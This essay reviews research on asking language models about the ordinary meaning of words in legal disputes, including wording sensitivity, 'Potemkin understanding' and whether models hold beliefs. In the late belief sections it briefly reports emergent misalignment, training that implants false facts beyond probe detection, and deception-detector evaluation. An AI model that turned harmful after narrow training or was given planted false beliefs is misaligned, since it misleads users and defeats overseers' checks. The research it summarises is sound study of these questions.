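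Jonathan Choi tested how rewording the questions affected models' answers in the five contract disputes that Hoffman and Arbel had used. They had tried 20 paraphrases written by a model. Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 for each dispute and measured how the relative probability of the two possible answers changed. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, report that he found considerable sensitivity to wording across several models and training methods. They also point out that some of his paraphrases changed the wording substantially. A good model should change its answer if a paraphrase changes the question's meaning.

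### Insurance disputes in nine wordings

To avoid that problem, Purushothama and colleagues wrote their rewordings by hand and kept the question's content the same. They used 138 short insurance disputes from an earlier study. In that study, 1,338 American native speakers of English had judged whether a policy covered a loss, with about 30 judgments per dispute. In one dispute, a policy covers car accessories, and an accident damages a GPS device in the car. The researchers prompted the model to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory" and then decide whether the policy applies.

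The researchers put every dispute to each of 15 models in nine wordings. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" (or of the two options) as the first token of the answer instead of sampling replies, so sampling noise couldn't affect the comparison. The table shows how often each wording produced an answer that differed from the majority of that model's nine answers to the same dispute.

| Wording of the question | Disagreed with the model's majority answer |
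|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A. not covered, B. covered | 24% |
| Choose: A. covered, B. not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

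All nine wordings led to the same conclusion in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. When the question changed from "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered", the share of disputes that Llama 3.1 70B judged to be covered shifted by 44 percentage points. For the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B, the shift was 46 points.

These figures can make a model look sensitive to wording when it is ignoring the question. If a model always answers "yes" and always chooses option A, its answers mean that John is covered in five of the nine wordings and that he isn't in the other four. The smallest post-trained Llama model answered the plain yes-or-no question the same way in all 138 disputes, and its nine answers split five to four in 129 of them. It was probably favouring particular tokens regardless of the question. That is a good reason not to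 consult it, but we can learn little from it about how a more capable model responds to rewording.

GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, did much better. At least eight of its nine answers agreed in 68 of the 138 disputes, and at least seven agreed in 125. Many of its inconsistencies may come from wordings that would confuse people too, such as "do you disagree that John is not covered". However, when the four most troublesome wordings were left out, the answers to the other five all agreed in only 33% of cases across all models, compared with about 6% if each answer were a coin toss.

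A party to a lawsuit can try different prompts until one gives the answer it wants. Hoffman and Arbel argued that the method needn't be perfectly accurate as long as it's harder to misuse than the alternatives. Publishing the prompt, as Newsom recommends, only partly prevents misuse, because readers can't see the prompts that a lawyer tried and discarded. But they can test their own rewordings of the published prompt, which is easier than checking every dictionary a judge might have opened.

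### Agreement with people

Even a model that gives the same answer under every wording could be wrong about what people understand. Purushothama and colleagues therefore compared the models' probabilities with the share of people who thought the policy covered the loss. For each dispute, they calculated

$$\Delta = p(\text{covered}) - p(\text{not covered})$$

and fitted a straight line that predicted the human share from $\Delta$. The measure of fit, $R^2$, is the proportion of the variation in the human shares that the line accounts for.

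With each model's best wording, $R^2$ was 0.60 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B. None of the other 13 models exceeded 0.27. With one wording, Llama 3.3 70B tended to give "covered" a higher probability in disputes where fewer people thought so. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because each dispute had only about 30 human judgments, which leaves the human shares uncertain by up to 9 percentage points.

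GPT-4's probabilities predicted the human majority in 83% of disputes, after the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cutoff. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. GPT-4 sometimes strongly favoured an answer that most people did not share. In one dispute, an artist fills a bathtub with paint for dipping sculptures, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers an "escape of water" from an internal source. GPT-4 favoured coverage with a $\Delta$ of 0.85, but only 17% of people agreed.

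Purushothama and colleagues report that Eric Martínez got similar numbers from disputes that courts had already decided, but drew the opposite conclusion. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the disputes, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez also surveyed judges and lawyers, and concluded that models can track what laypeople think at least as reliably as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges shouldn't trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning. Comparing the model with courts, as Martínez does, seems to me a fairer test of whether chatbots could help than counting how often the model fails, but a judge still needs some way to recognise the paint case.

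Newer models appear to be less sensitive to wording. In a 2026 follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, rewording the questions changed GPT-5's answers relatively little when it reasoned before answering, though its agreement with people still fell short. Ronald Sandgrund, who wrote the Colorado Lawyer article, noticed a similar change in an informal test. For nearly three years he asked chatbots about "Wilderness Frisbee", a game that he believes has only one published source. No two answers were the same, and many contained invented details. But in June 2026, the three leading models all gave accurate and consistent answers.

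### Talk about words and use of words

Newsom's argument about training data depends on a model drawing on all the sentences in which people use a word. But a question about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" most resembles text in which people discuss meanings, such as dictionary entries, textbooks and online language forums. Purushothama and colleagues think models probably imitate or summarise that kind of text. If so, the answer reflects what people say about the word, which can differ from how they use it. Someone might define landscaping as work with plants and still use "landscapers" for the crew that built their patio.

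The answers in *Snell* fit this explanation. Snell's lawyers had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping, which refers to "the visible features of an area of land", and ChatGPT's and Bard's definitions both contain that phrase. Newsom may therefore have received two paraphrases of a source already in the brief. Asking each model a hundred times wouldn't have revealed this, and their agreement is weak evidence if both learned the definition from the same page.

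One reply is that the origin of an answer doesn't matter if it matches what people understand. Purushothama and colleagues accept this in principle, which is why they compared the models with people. Another reply, that dictionaries are also writing about words, is true, but Merriam-Webster's editors consult a database of examples of use before they write a definition, and nothing guarantees that a chatbot's answer rests on anything similar.

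Newsom has since refined his position. In a 2026 article that Colorado Lawyer describes, he and his chief law clerk, Alana Frederick, distinguish a text's ordinary meaning from its ordinary understanding, which depends on context. In one of their examples, a railway requires tickets for animals, and a teacher boards with a basket of live snails. Snails are animals, but many people wouldn't understand the rule to cover them. Newsom and Frederick think models can help with this kind of understanding. To test that, a prober would have to give the model the rule and its setting, because a definition of "animal" wouldn't be enough.

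Other scholars would rather study directly how people use words. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert argue that searching collections of real text is better than asking chatbots, despite the size of the models' training data. In *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, Gries (2026) proposes combining such collections with embedding models, which represent words as lists of numbers and don't write answers. He expects this method to be easier to replicate, and it can handle words that didn't exist when the texts were collected.

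Post-training adds another step between everyday usage and a chatbot's answer. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests shape the models, which makes them unreliable guides to language. A base model would avoid some of that influence but may not be much use to a court. In the insurance test, the base version of Llama 70B reached an $R^2$ of 0.25 with its best wording, less than half the post-trained version's. This could be because base models are bad at answering questions, even when they have learned how people use the words.

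## Models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

A chatbot's definition of a word can be correct even when the chatbot misuses the word, if the definition mostly repeats what people have written about it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Seven models defined 32 concepts, such as "haiku" and "sunk cost fallacy", and then applied them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, but the models did much worse at recognising, writing and editing examples.

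The study's seven models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL 72B) date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. The study's main question is when a correct definition is evidence of anything more, and that question doesn't depend on the models' age.

### Why a definition is better evidence in people

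A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume the pupil can also recognise one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this assumption works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will both define and write haikus incorrectly, so one question is enough to expose the mistake.

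To make this exact, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$. It takes any relevant text, such as a poem or a proposed definition, and returns 1 if the text is valid and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of questions for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

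A person who answers every question in a keystone set $S$ correctly must have the correct interpretation. If people only ever thought a haiku was 5-7-5 or 5-8-5, asking for the definition would be a keystone set by itself. But a model might give the 5-7-5 definition and also accept any short poem about nature as a haiku. No person has that interpretation, so it lies outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, and the model's correct definition doesn't guarantee that it has the correct interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call such cases potemkins, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

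The main example in "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" is about rhyme. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It was then given a poem with the last word of the third line missing. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out", as "about" does. GPT-4o chose "soft", but when asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no. It could state the rule and judge the rhyme, but it didn't use both when it filled in the word. "Soft" sounds more like "frost" and "lost", which may have made it more probable.

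### What the models got wrong

The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers looked at its answers on three tasks. In classification, the model labeled an example as an instance of the concept or not. In generation, it wrote an instance that met extra conditions, such as a text about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". In editing, the model changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

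The reported failure rates are 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing, but they aren't on the same scale. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification errors to make 1 mean chance:

$$\text{classification rate} = 2 \times \text{share of wrong answers}$$

A classification rate of 0.55 means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. The other two rates are simply the share of answers that were wrong. The models therefore made fewer errors in classification than in the other tasks, even though its rate is the highest.

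The table gives plain shares of wrong answers. The rows for the three subjects are averages over the seven models.

| Concepts | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of subjects. Game theory accounted for 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that subject.

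### How much of this is misunderstanding

Some of the tasks would be hard even for people who understand the concept. One game theory prompt asked for a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player can do better without another doing worse), and sometimes required every number to be different. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed all their generation tasks in game theory, but this may reflect difficulty with constructing number puzzles more than with the concepts.

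The grading is another weak point. Models had to decide whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as naive cynicism. Three psychologists labelled each post and the majority label counted as correct, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with one of the three experts. The researchers graded the definitions and many of the literary answers themselves.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study didn't test any people on the same tasks. Its author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The post also argues that doubling inflates the numbers, but it mistakenly halves all three rates when only the classification rate was doubled.

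Mancoridis and colleagues reply to the worry about difficulty with examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. GPT-4o stated the triangle inequality correctly but couldn't name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, where any number between 5 and 9 would do. The failure is convincing, but the researchers selected such examples for this purpose, and neither the triangle inequality nor the ABAB scheme is among the 32 concepts. The examples therefore prove that such errors happen but don't show what share of the 40% they make up.

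The researchers also considered whether a definition alone is too small a keystone set. They calculated how often a model would get all ten classification questions right after a correct definition, and then after a correct definition plus four correct classifications. The figure rose from 0.19 to 0.40, which they call a modest gain. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard. If the questions were independent, 0.19 would correspond to 85% accuracy on each one, and 0.40 to 91%.

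A model may also answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. A base model may fail a test because it can't answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the ability. This is a reason to repeat a use test in several formats before concluding that a model lacks a concept.

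### Whether a model accepts its own examples

Checking a model's answers against each other requires no answer key. Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model judged whether its own example was a true instance. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, or 0.22 when doubled as before. The doubled rate was 0.64 for GPT-4o, but 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, which both reason before they answer.

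These contradictions show that some errors don't come from a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept. A model that consistently treated 5-8-5 as the haiku form would write 5-8-5 poems, accept them as haikus, and score zero on this test.

A more general version starts from questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. If a model answers a question correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and makes a copy of each answer with a subtle error added. It then grades both versions. Of these grades, 31% were unexpected, which gives a doubled rate of 0.62. In one example, Claude correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked this answer as incorrect. The procedure would also have counted a mismatch if the answer had been wrong and the grade right.

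Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also accept its own wrong answers without anyone noticing. That argument assumes every mismatch comes from misunderstanding the concept, but a mismatch could also come from careless proofreading. Suppose a model approves all its correct answers but detects only 14% of the subtle errors. If half the answers contain such an error, it gives the wrong grade 43% of the time, which doubles to a rate of 0.86, the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Poor proofreading may also explain why o3-mini hardly ever rejected its own examples but still had a rate of 0.66 here.

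According to Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, an earlier study from 2024 found a related gap, in which GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about text and images that AI had generated.

### Newer models

Two follow-ups from 2026 tested more recent models, though neither repeated the original 32-concept benchmark. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured self-agreement in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging examples they had written to be valid, and 0.67 when judging examples they had written to be invalid. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69.

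The mean of 0.89 and 0.67 is 0.78, the same as the older models' result on this scale (1 minus 0.22). The concepts and prompts were different, so models may still have improved, but the problem clearly remained in late 2025.

A self-consistent model can still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' self-consistency scores with a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on it. A tendency to approve whatever is in the prompt could produce some of the consistency, and the researchers say more work is needed to separate the two.

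*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapts the original study to ARC, puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids show a hidden rule. The usual test is to apply the rule to a new grid. The paper adds five other tests: writing the rule as a program, recognising valid pairs, creating a pair, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from a result. It covers five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly at low reasoning effort.

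On 400 public puzzles, the models passed the usual test 63% to 89% of the time but passed all five other tests only 21% to 58% of the time. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five at most 8% of the time. Part of the gap between passing one test and passing five is expected, because a model with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass them all only 33% of the time. The models passed all five more often than they would have if the tests were independent, so a model that passed one test on a puzzle was more likely to pass the others.

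Writing the definition was among the hardest tasks here, whereas it was by far the easiest in the 2025 study. A model can't recall a textbook definition of a newly invented rule, and the definition had to work as a program on hundreds of grids. The difference supports the suspicion that fluent definitions of familiar concepts depend heavily on recall, although the stricter checking also made the task harder.

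Beger and colleagues also looked at cases where a model's program was correct but its answer to another test was wrong. The program agreed with the answer in only 21% of these cases, which they take as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. The contradictions are real, but the low percentage is nearly guaranteed, because a correct program can agree with a wrong answer only where the program departs from the official rule. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how often models contradict themselves overall.

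### When a model uses its own definition

The best current models almost always follow a definition given in the prompt. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), GPT-6 Astra followed a new meaning on 99.8% of 1,244 items, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, did so on 63%.

Wu and Xiao also tested definitions written by the model itself. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, gave some ordinary words special meanings, and wrote 761 multiple-choice questions about how the terms are used. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 70% right with no definition, 97% with the official one, and 71% with an explanation it had written without seeing the source.

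The explanation corrected 86 answers and spoiled 79, a net gain of only 7, although at least 22% of the answers changed. If the explanation had described the meaning the model was already using, few answers should have changed. Some of the changes may come from adding text to the prompt, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's definition describes how it uses the word.

Asking again would often have failed to expose the wrong reading. In a related test, DeepSeek V4 Flash first answered 229 of the questions incorrectly, and on 93 of these it repeated its wrong answer in all ten further samples.

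### What a use test adds

When nearly every definition is correct, a correct definition provides little information about use. Suppose a model can reliably apply 60% of a set of concepts and defines 94.2% of them correctly. Even if it correctly defines every concept it can apply, it must also define most of the others correctly. A correct definition then raises the chance that it can apply a given concept from 60% to at most

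$$\frac{0.60}{0.942} \approx 64\%$$

Ten yes-or-no cases give much stronger evidence of whether a model can apply its definition. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of getting all ten right, compared with 4% for a model that is right 72.5% of the time (the average in the 2025 study) and about 0.1% for one that guesses. These figures assume that the cases are independent, so they don't apply to ten near-copies of one example.

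A researcher studying a model's implicit definition of a word should compare the model's answers with its own stated definition, not with the correct one. If a model defines a haiku as 5-8-5 and accepts only 5-8-5 poems, its definition is wrong but accurately describes how it uses the word. For "landscaping", the researcher could sample the model's definition, have another reader decide which of twenty jobs it covers, and ask the model about each job in a new conversation. Jobs that the definition leaves undecided, perhaps including the trampoline, can't count as contradictions. The plug-in test for invented words also compares a definition with behaviour, but here the model doesn't see its definition while it answers.

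Varying the task also helps expose failures. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and compared two ways of using the same number of calls. Running five different tests once each exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for running one test five times. So after a few yes-or-no cases, asking the model to write an example or correct a faulty one is a better use of the next calls.

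## Whether a favoured definition is something the model believes

Suppose a model defines "harm" as injury to a person in 90 of 100 samples. It is tempting to conclude that the model believes harm is injury to a person, but that takes several steps:

1. The definition appears in 90 of 100 samples.
2. So the model's probabilities favour it after this prompt.
3. So they would favour it after any prompt that leaves the meaning open.
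4. So the model uses the word with this meaning in other tasks.
5. So the model believes that the word means this.

Chance is unlikely to undermine step 2, since the standard error is only 3 percentage points. But the method itself can create a favourite, as happened when the coin chains produced a false prior. Step 3 fails when the wording of the prompt determines the answer, as it did when GPT-4o mini defined "bat" only as an animal in simple language. Step 4 fails when a model states a rule correctly and then misapplies it, as GPT-4o did with rhymes.

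More samples can't settle step 5, because philosophers disagree about what a belief is. The 90% doesn't measure the model's confidence either. A base model could be almost certain that nine in ten writers define harm as injury, in which case the percentage would describe the writers. An assistant could be just as certain of one meaning and still vary its answers because several definitions are good enough.

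### Definitions as lines in a script

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot's answers express a character. A chatbot built on a base model continues a kind of script in which a helpful assistant talks to a user, so the most likely next line is whatever such an assistant would say. If the script described a seventeenth-century judge, the most likely definition of "harm" would be different. On this view, a cleverer prompt could not bring out a real opinion behind the characters, because the program that produces them has no beliefs, even if the characters appear to.

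Their best argument uses the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers yes-or-no questions about it, and finally names it. If the user regenerates only the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had never chosen one. Someone could try this with "crane" by asking a chatbot to settle silently on one sense and answer questions about it. If regenerating the last reply sometimes changes the sense from the bird to the machine, the chatbot had not settled on one.

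Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden monologue in which the chatbot records its choice would easily fix this. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, so the argument is now weaker within a single conversation. It still applies across conversations, because each new conversation starts without the earlier notes.

Repeated sampling is still useful under the role-play account, and Shanahan and colleagues use it to tell apart different sources of false statements. A chatbot that is making things up will give very different answers when the user regenerates the reply. One whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions, because its parameters encode that answer. A chatbot playing a deceiver may also repeat itself, but its story is likely to change with the listener. So 90 matching definitions of "harm" suggest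 that the parameters encode this definition, at least for the character who is speaking.

The account is strongest for base models, its main subject. According to the account, the effect of further training is unclear, and the distinction between the character and the program may start to break down. When a developer trains a model to play one assistant in almost every conversation, it is harder to say what in the model is not part of that role.

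### A stable way of speaking and acting

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel holds that belief works like extraversion. Someone is an extravert if they behave, think and feel like one across many situations, however their brain works. Likewise, if two friends drew the same conclusions, made the same choices and had the same feelings about a subject, we would want one word for what they share, even if their brains worked quite differently.

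Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of ordinary belief, and whether language models have any is disputed. He therefore defines a weaker notion, written "belief*", that leaves experience out. For a language model to believe* that harm means injury to a person, it would have to meet roughly these conditions:

- It consistently gives this meaning when asked.
- It often relies on the meaning when another question depends on it.
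- It rarely contradicts the meaning or says it doesn't know.
- It draws the obvious consequences, for example that damage to an empty car is not harm.
- It keeps to all this unless it receives evidence against the meaning.

Ninety matching samples are evidence only for the first condition and part of the third. Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 generally didn't meet the conditions. For example, ChatGPT 4.5's answers sometimes favoured waffles over eggs, sometimes eggs over waffles, and sometimes neither. But he found models very stable on common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France. A model may therefore have a belief* about "lemon" and none about "harm".

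Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case a model answered 16 prompts. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. The researchers then tried to predict some of a model's answers from the others using a single number per case, the degree of belief $z$. The probability that the model takes an action is

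$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed for each prompt. A large $\beta$ means that the model acts almost whenever $z$ is above some threshold. Suppose a bet wins two points or loses one, so that it pays on average to accept whenever the chance of winning is above a third. If $\beta$ is 4 and the threshold is correct, the model accepts 94% of the time when $z$ is 0.5 and 6% of the time when $z$ is 0.2. If $\beta$ is 1, the figures are 67% and 33%, and $z$ says much less about what the model will do.

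For the most capable models, this one number accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers it was used to predict. Asking such a model for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance. Weaker models were less consistent. They often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the action as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent.

This is good evidence that "belief" can be a useful word for predicting what capable models do. But the evidence concerns facts about patients and players, and nobody seems to have run the same test on word meanings. In a test of "harm", the number would stand for how clearly a case counts as harm. The prompts could ask the model to label the case, decide whether to compensate the victim, or advise someone who wants to avoid causing harm.

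### A state inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. An economist can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can read and edit every number inside an open model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, some pattern that marks a sentence as true or false and helps to determine the output. They ask four things of it:

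- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned.
- **Coherence:** it gives compatible verdicts on related sentences, so a sentence and its negation don't both come out true.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

All four come in degrees, and the first two are too weak by themselves. Researchers had trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal numbers, to tell true sentences from false ones. It did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not", its accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A coherence test can also pick out the wrong property, because "most Westerners believe this" and "this is true" apply to nearly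 the same sentences among the sort of facts that researchers use for training.

It is harder to tell whether a probe detects truth or popular opinion when the claims are definitions, because the ordinary meaning of a word depends on how people use it. "This is what the word means" and "most speakers accept this" are almost always both true or both false, so a researcher would need words for which they differ. For example, a banana is a berry to a botanist but not to most shoppers, so a probe for botanical truth and a probe for popular opinion should give different results for "a banana is a berry".

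To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change it and watch the output. If they move the internal numbers for a true sentence towards "false" and the model's answers get worse in the expected way, the model was probably relying on those numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that this is harder to test for belief than for grammar. Changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make the model write "is" instead of "are", but the effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is doing.

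Schwitzgebel would object that a creature with entirely different insides could still believe things. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that, on many theories, belief requires no internal representation. Their standards are meant for language models, where internal evidence is plentiful and behaviour can mislead. If no model met the standards, they would accept that result and find it much less helpful to speak of models' beliefs.

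### Other people's meaning and the model's own

A lexicographer can know that many people say "literally" for emphasis and never do so herself. Her belief about how people use the word is separate from her own habit of using it. Step 5 does not distinguish the two. "The model believes that 'harm' means injury" may describe the model's belief about how English speakers use the word, or the concept the model applies when it decides whether a request is harmful.

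A model's definition of a word mostly reflects how English speakers use it. The concept the model itself applies shows in how it sorts cases, and Wu and Xiao's test with invented vocabularies suggested that this concept can differ from the definition.

Surveys can show whether a belief about English speakers is correct, and a probe can test whether the model represents a sentence such as "most people call this harm" as true. But a working concept isn't a sentence, so it can't be true or false. Three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for grammatical properties, and that Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, seem to fit it better. An internal pattern would have to carry information about whether a case involves harm, the model would have to use that pattern, and it would have to be possible for the pattern to misrepresent a case.

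### Base models, assistants and personas

A base model predicts how a text continues, and the prompt could come from a legal textbook, a school exercise or a novel. If 90 of 100 continuations define harm as injury, the other ten may therefore come from different imagined authors. At most, one could infer that the model has a belief about what authors write.

A post-trained model has one main speaker, the assistant, so it makes more sense to ask whether that speaker has a settled meaning for the word. But training may have changed what the assistant says without changing what the model represents as true. A system prompt, the developer's standing instruction at the start of a conversation, can do the same. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part, and considers their beliefs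 far more dependent on context than those of people or animals.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes what a model internally represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, including Darwin, and used a probe to score false statements that each character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. They trained the probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled its scores so that 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. A system prompt made the model identify as the character every time but had little effect on its internal representation of truth.

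The researchers also trained the model in several ways. They then presented a false claim as the model's own statement and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | Shift in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
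| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is a broad turn towards harmful behaviour after training on narrow bad examples, here bad medical advice. Its row uses different claims from the others, and its probe score is for claims that deny or praise historical atrocities, so it isn't strictly comparable with them. The first two rows still differ strikingly. A model that had learned to answer like Darwin usually gave up Darwin's errors when challenged, often while staying in character, but when a claim was true and Darwin also believed it, the model stood by it 65% of the time.

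These results count against the idea that there is nothing behind the role, because something in the model still represented the ether as false while the character affirmed it. However, Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be tracking how plausible or common a statement is. Its score also only weakly predicted whether the model would defend a statement. Deliberate training can change the score too. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on documents that presented false facts as true, probes couldn't distinguish the most plausible of them from real knowledge.

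It is sensible to sample definitions without a persona and then with several. If a model defines harm as "loss or damage giving rise to a claim" only when the system prompt makes it a lawyer, the definition probably comes from the persona. Challenging the definition and asking a question whose answer depends on it can help show whether the model believes it.

A model may even hold a belief only within a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, and then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the passages. So if a model defines harm as injury in ninety conversations and in another way in ten, it could still have a settled definition within each conversation.

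### Asking models about their own states

This would be easier if a model could look at its own working concept and report it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not infer the state from text it has already written. Finally, it must register the state as its own before reporting it, which is the hardest condition to test.

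A textbook definition can easily meet the first condition and fail the second. The model would give the same definition of "harm" even if an engineer had altered how it sorts cases. The invented words were a better test in this respect, but the style of some of Gemma's descriptions may have revealed the answer, which the third condition is meant to rule out.

Lindsey tested whether models could detect a concept put into them. Lindsey took the internal numbers a Claude model produced for "Tell me about dust", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's internal numbers while it answered another question. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then named it.

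Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test and now well behind the newest, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. The ordinary versions of the Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best, which is a mildly encouraging sign that the method could work for "harm". Base models claimed to detect a thought no more often with an injection than without one. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found that detection was strongest when a post-trained model spoke as its usual assistant, so the ability seems to depend largely on post-training.

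A model can notice an injected concept without knowing what it is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in 1% to 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". When the researchers inserted the concept word earlier as the model's own reply, correct naming improved more than detection did.

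They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then fill in the content by other means. Even the evidence for detection needs careful interpretation, because an injection also made Qwen agree to strange suggestions. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a related criticism, that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to their input.

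"Apple" looks like a default answer, like GPT-J's answers about people who belong to groups. A fluent account of what the model "really means" by a word could also be a default answer.

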